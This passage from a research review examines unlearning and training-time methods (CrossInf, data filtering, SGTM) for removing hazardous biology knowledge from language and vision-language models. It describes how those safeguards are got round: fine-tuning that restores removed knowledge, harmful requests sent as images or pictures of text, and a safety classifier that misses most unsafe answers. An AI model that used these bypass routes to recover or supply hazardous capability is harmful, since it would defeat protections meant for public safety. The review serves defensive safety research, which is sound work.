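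Most of that improvement came from CIR. MCU lowered the biology score after retraining by another 3.3 points, which could easily be chance if the test had about as many questions as Deeb and Roger's. When MCU removed two directions instead of eight, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, higher than without MCU. Xiao and colleagues tested only one kind of attack in their main experiments, and they note that other ways of recovering the knowledge may require additional defences. Even so, these results weaken the case that unlearning in a finished model can never last.

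A developer may also want to stop a released model from learning something dangerous it doesn't already know. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, found that existing methods do this poorly. They trained a small Qwen model to suppress answers about invented authors it had never encountered, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. With RMU, one of the existing methods, a score for how readily the model reproduced those facts rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

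Localization helped somewhat. Li and colleagues briefly trained a disposable copy of the model to see which MLP units changed most, and found that the same units tended to change most during the real fine-tuning. Blocking updates to the top 10% of units in each layer reduced learning by 24%, more than blocking the same number of random units did, but about three quarters of the learning still happened through the rest of the model. Their full method pushes such units into a range where training barely affects them. They report that, on the WMDP benchmark, it resists fine-tuning better than existing methods.

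### Harmful requests in words and in pictures

All of these experiments used text, but people can also use images to ask a vision-language model for something harmful. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning with text requests carries over to requests with images, and vice versa. They trained LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS on one kind of request or the other to replace harmful responses with a fixed refusal. This training targets the models' willingness to answer, so the results don't show whether they lost expert knowledge.

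Balaji and colleagues scored the responses in two ways. The first counts every response without a standard refusal phrase, including a lot of harmless gibberish. The second uses Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies responses as safe or unsafe.

After unlearning with text, Llama Guard flagged fewer than 0.5% of the responses to harmful images in all three models. Unlearning with images transferred less well to text requests. The table covers 72 harmful text requests and lists the percentage of responses that contained no refusal, then the percentage that Llama Guard flagged.

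| Model | Before | After unlearning with images | With CrossInf |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 / 36.1 | 40.3 / 13.9 | 43.1 / 1.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 / 15.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 |
| IDEFICS | 100.0 / 31.9 | 31.9 / 9.7 | 27.8 / 0.0 |

With images as input, Llama Guard flagged only 2.4% of LLaVA's responses after the same unlearning. A developer who tested only with images would have missed most of the problem. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each connects images with text. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their image encoders and training, so three models are too few to be sure.

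They also tried limiting the changes to different parts of each model. Changing only the image encoder or only the connector had no effect on responses to text requests. This was inevitable in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, where text requests bypass both components.

The proposed remedy, CrossInf, is a form of localization. It scores individual modules, such as one attention matrix in layer 15, by estimating how strongly unlearning one kind of request through that module would affect responses to the other kind. It then changes only the highest-scoring modules, which in these tests were the top 50% in LLaVA and the top 30% in the other two models. CrossInf needs some requests of the other kind to compute the scores, but it does not train on them.

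In LLaVA, CrossInf reduced the number of flagged responses from ten to one. The number of responses without a refusal rose slightly, which Balaji and colleagues attribute to incoherent answers. They compared CrossInf with changing every module. Changing an equal number of random modules would better test whether the scores find the right modules, because freezing half of the model could help by itself.

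The strong result for unlearning with text was also fragile. Its test images were pictures of written requests, all in a similar style. When Balaji and colleagues tested the same text-unlearned models on a more varied set of pictures of written requests, Llama Guard flagged 16–39% of the responses, and 58–69% contained no refusal. Their results table doesn't include the original models' scores on these pictures, so it is unclear how much of the earlier behaviour had returned.

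CrossInf reduced the flagged share to zero in all three models. It also lowered the share without a refusal to 47.1% in LLaVA, 13.5% in InstructBLIP and 3.8% in IDEFICS, but these figures use whichever setting worked best on this test. With the settings from the previous table, the shares were 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%. InstructBLIP's 63.5% is worse than its 57.7% without CrossInf.

Some responses may be unsafe even when Llama Guard flags none. In a sample checked by human annotators after unlearning, it missed 74% of the responses they judged unsafe. At that rate, it would miss all five in a set of five unsafe responses more than a fifth of the time. The annotators did confirm that unlearning had an effect, as the share of responses they judged unsafe fell by 36 percentage points.

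The methods changed accuracy on ordinary picture questions by less than two points in LLaVA and InstructBLIP. In IDEFICS, unlearning with images lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 11.5%, while CrossInf raised it to 31.7%.

The unlearning in LLaVA seems to have been shallow. After unlearning with text, the model responded to 1% of harmful images without refusing, down from 86%. Yet its hidden states for those images barely changed, with a similarity of 0.95 to the originals, where 1 means no change. The model probably learned to refuse late in its processing and kept most of its knowledge.

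### Keeping the knowledge out during training

The alternative is to stop a model from learning dangerous material, which O'Brien and colleagues did by filtering the training data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. One version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8–9% of the total. Another used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

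They then trained text-only models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. On the tests least open to guessing, the filtered models scored no better than chance on hazardous biology, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text did not bring them up to the unfiltered model's level. Fine-tuning usually undoes unlearning within a few hundred steps, whereas this attack ran for 10,000.

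The attack was still modest in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run it could probably continue for longer. They think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since creating WMDP cost more than $200,000.

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt, which is a more serious weakness for troubleshooting. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model may lack the facts but keep the reading and reasoning skills needed to apply them. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles hidden states for harmful text, made models worse at using such passages, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

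O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. A capability such as troubleshooting probably falls between the two.

A different approach lets the model learn the material but controls where it goes. In 2024, Cloud and colleagues introduced Gradient Routing, which confines chosen knowledge to a reserved set of weights that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called SGTM. Suppose the aim is to remove biology. Training then works as follows:

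1. When a document is clearly about biology, the training step updates only the reserved weights.
2. When a document is clearly about something else, SGTM switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. When the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method reverses the order of locate-then-edit, because the developer chooses where the knowledge will be stored before training. It also handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, unlabelled biology text mostly updates them too. In small models trained on English and Spanish stories, less of the unwanted language leaked into the other weights as model size grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

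Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text they had to retrain it on before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
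| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

SGTM therefore lasted as long as the strictest filtering and kept more knowledge of other subjects. It needed about 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text. The model was tiny by current standards, and predicting encyclopedia text is very different from troubleshooting an experiment.

The next table shows which approaches researchers tested on images in these studies.

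| Approach | How it uses location | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Editing lookup layers (Guo and colleagues) | Finds the layers by hand | Text-only |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU (Xiao and colleagues) | Avoids shared directions, without locating facts | Text-only |
| CrossInf (Balaji and colleagues) | Scores modules and changes the highest-scoring ones | Three vision-language models |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | Does not use it | Text-only |
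| SGTM (Shilov and colleagues) | Reserves weights before training | Text-only |

To extend either training method to vision-language models, the developer would have to filter or label diagrams, photographs and pictures of written pages as well as text, both in the image encoder's training and in the later training that connects it to the language model. The visual skills needed for dangerous tasks may be impossible to separate from ordinary ones. For example, a model that can interpret ordinary microscope images will keep that skill however carefully the developer removes hazardous documents.

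### What would count as removal

For a single fact, Deeb and Roger give a precise definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been different, the unlearned weights would show no trace of the difference.

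In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on text models up to mid-2026, including work on localized editing. They consider removing hazardous knowledge a meaningful defence only if the resulting model is equivalent to one trained without the material, and they concluded that no family of methods achieves this.

Shilov and colleagues' results suggest a practical way to measure the distance from this standard. Let $T_{\text{edited}}$ be the amount of training needed to restore a capability after editing, and $T_{\text{never}}$ the amount needed to teach it to a model that never had it. Their ratio is

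$$Q = \frac{T_{\text{edited}}}{T_{\text{never}}}$$

If the strictly filtered model stands in for one that never learned biology, $Q$ is about 0.14 for RMU and 1 for SGTM. A value well below 1 means the edit left behind something that speeds up relearning. Calculating $Q$ requires a comparison model, which would be very expensive to train at the size of a leading commercial system.

A developer who says that a vision-language model has lost a dangerous capability should be able to show all of the following:

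- On new expert tasks, the edited model does no better than a comparison model that never learned the material. The tasks should require several steps and include images.
- This holds for text, for images, for the two together and for pictures of text.
- Retraining on related material restores the capability no faster than it teaches it to the comparison model.
- People with reference material and search tools get no more help from the edited model than from the comparison model.
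- The model can still do legitimate work in the same field.
- Independent testers who know how the edit works have tried to reverse it and failed.

The retraining test also needs a limit on what counts as a successful attack. In their work on preemptive unlearning, Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model gains the forbidden capability and remains useful for other things. Without the second condition, an attacker could succeed against almost any model by training it on the test material until it could do little else.

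Editing can still be useful for more modest aims. If a company runs a model on its own servers and users cannot change the weights, unlearning can reduce harmful answers to ordinary requests and add a layer of protection behind other safeguards. It could also remove a single item, such as a private phone number, if the developer can test most of the ways of asking for it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could instead filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This would take advantage of the filtered model's ability to use information in its prompt, but it would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download.
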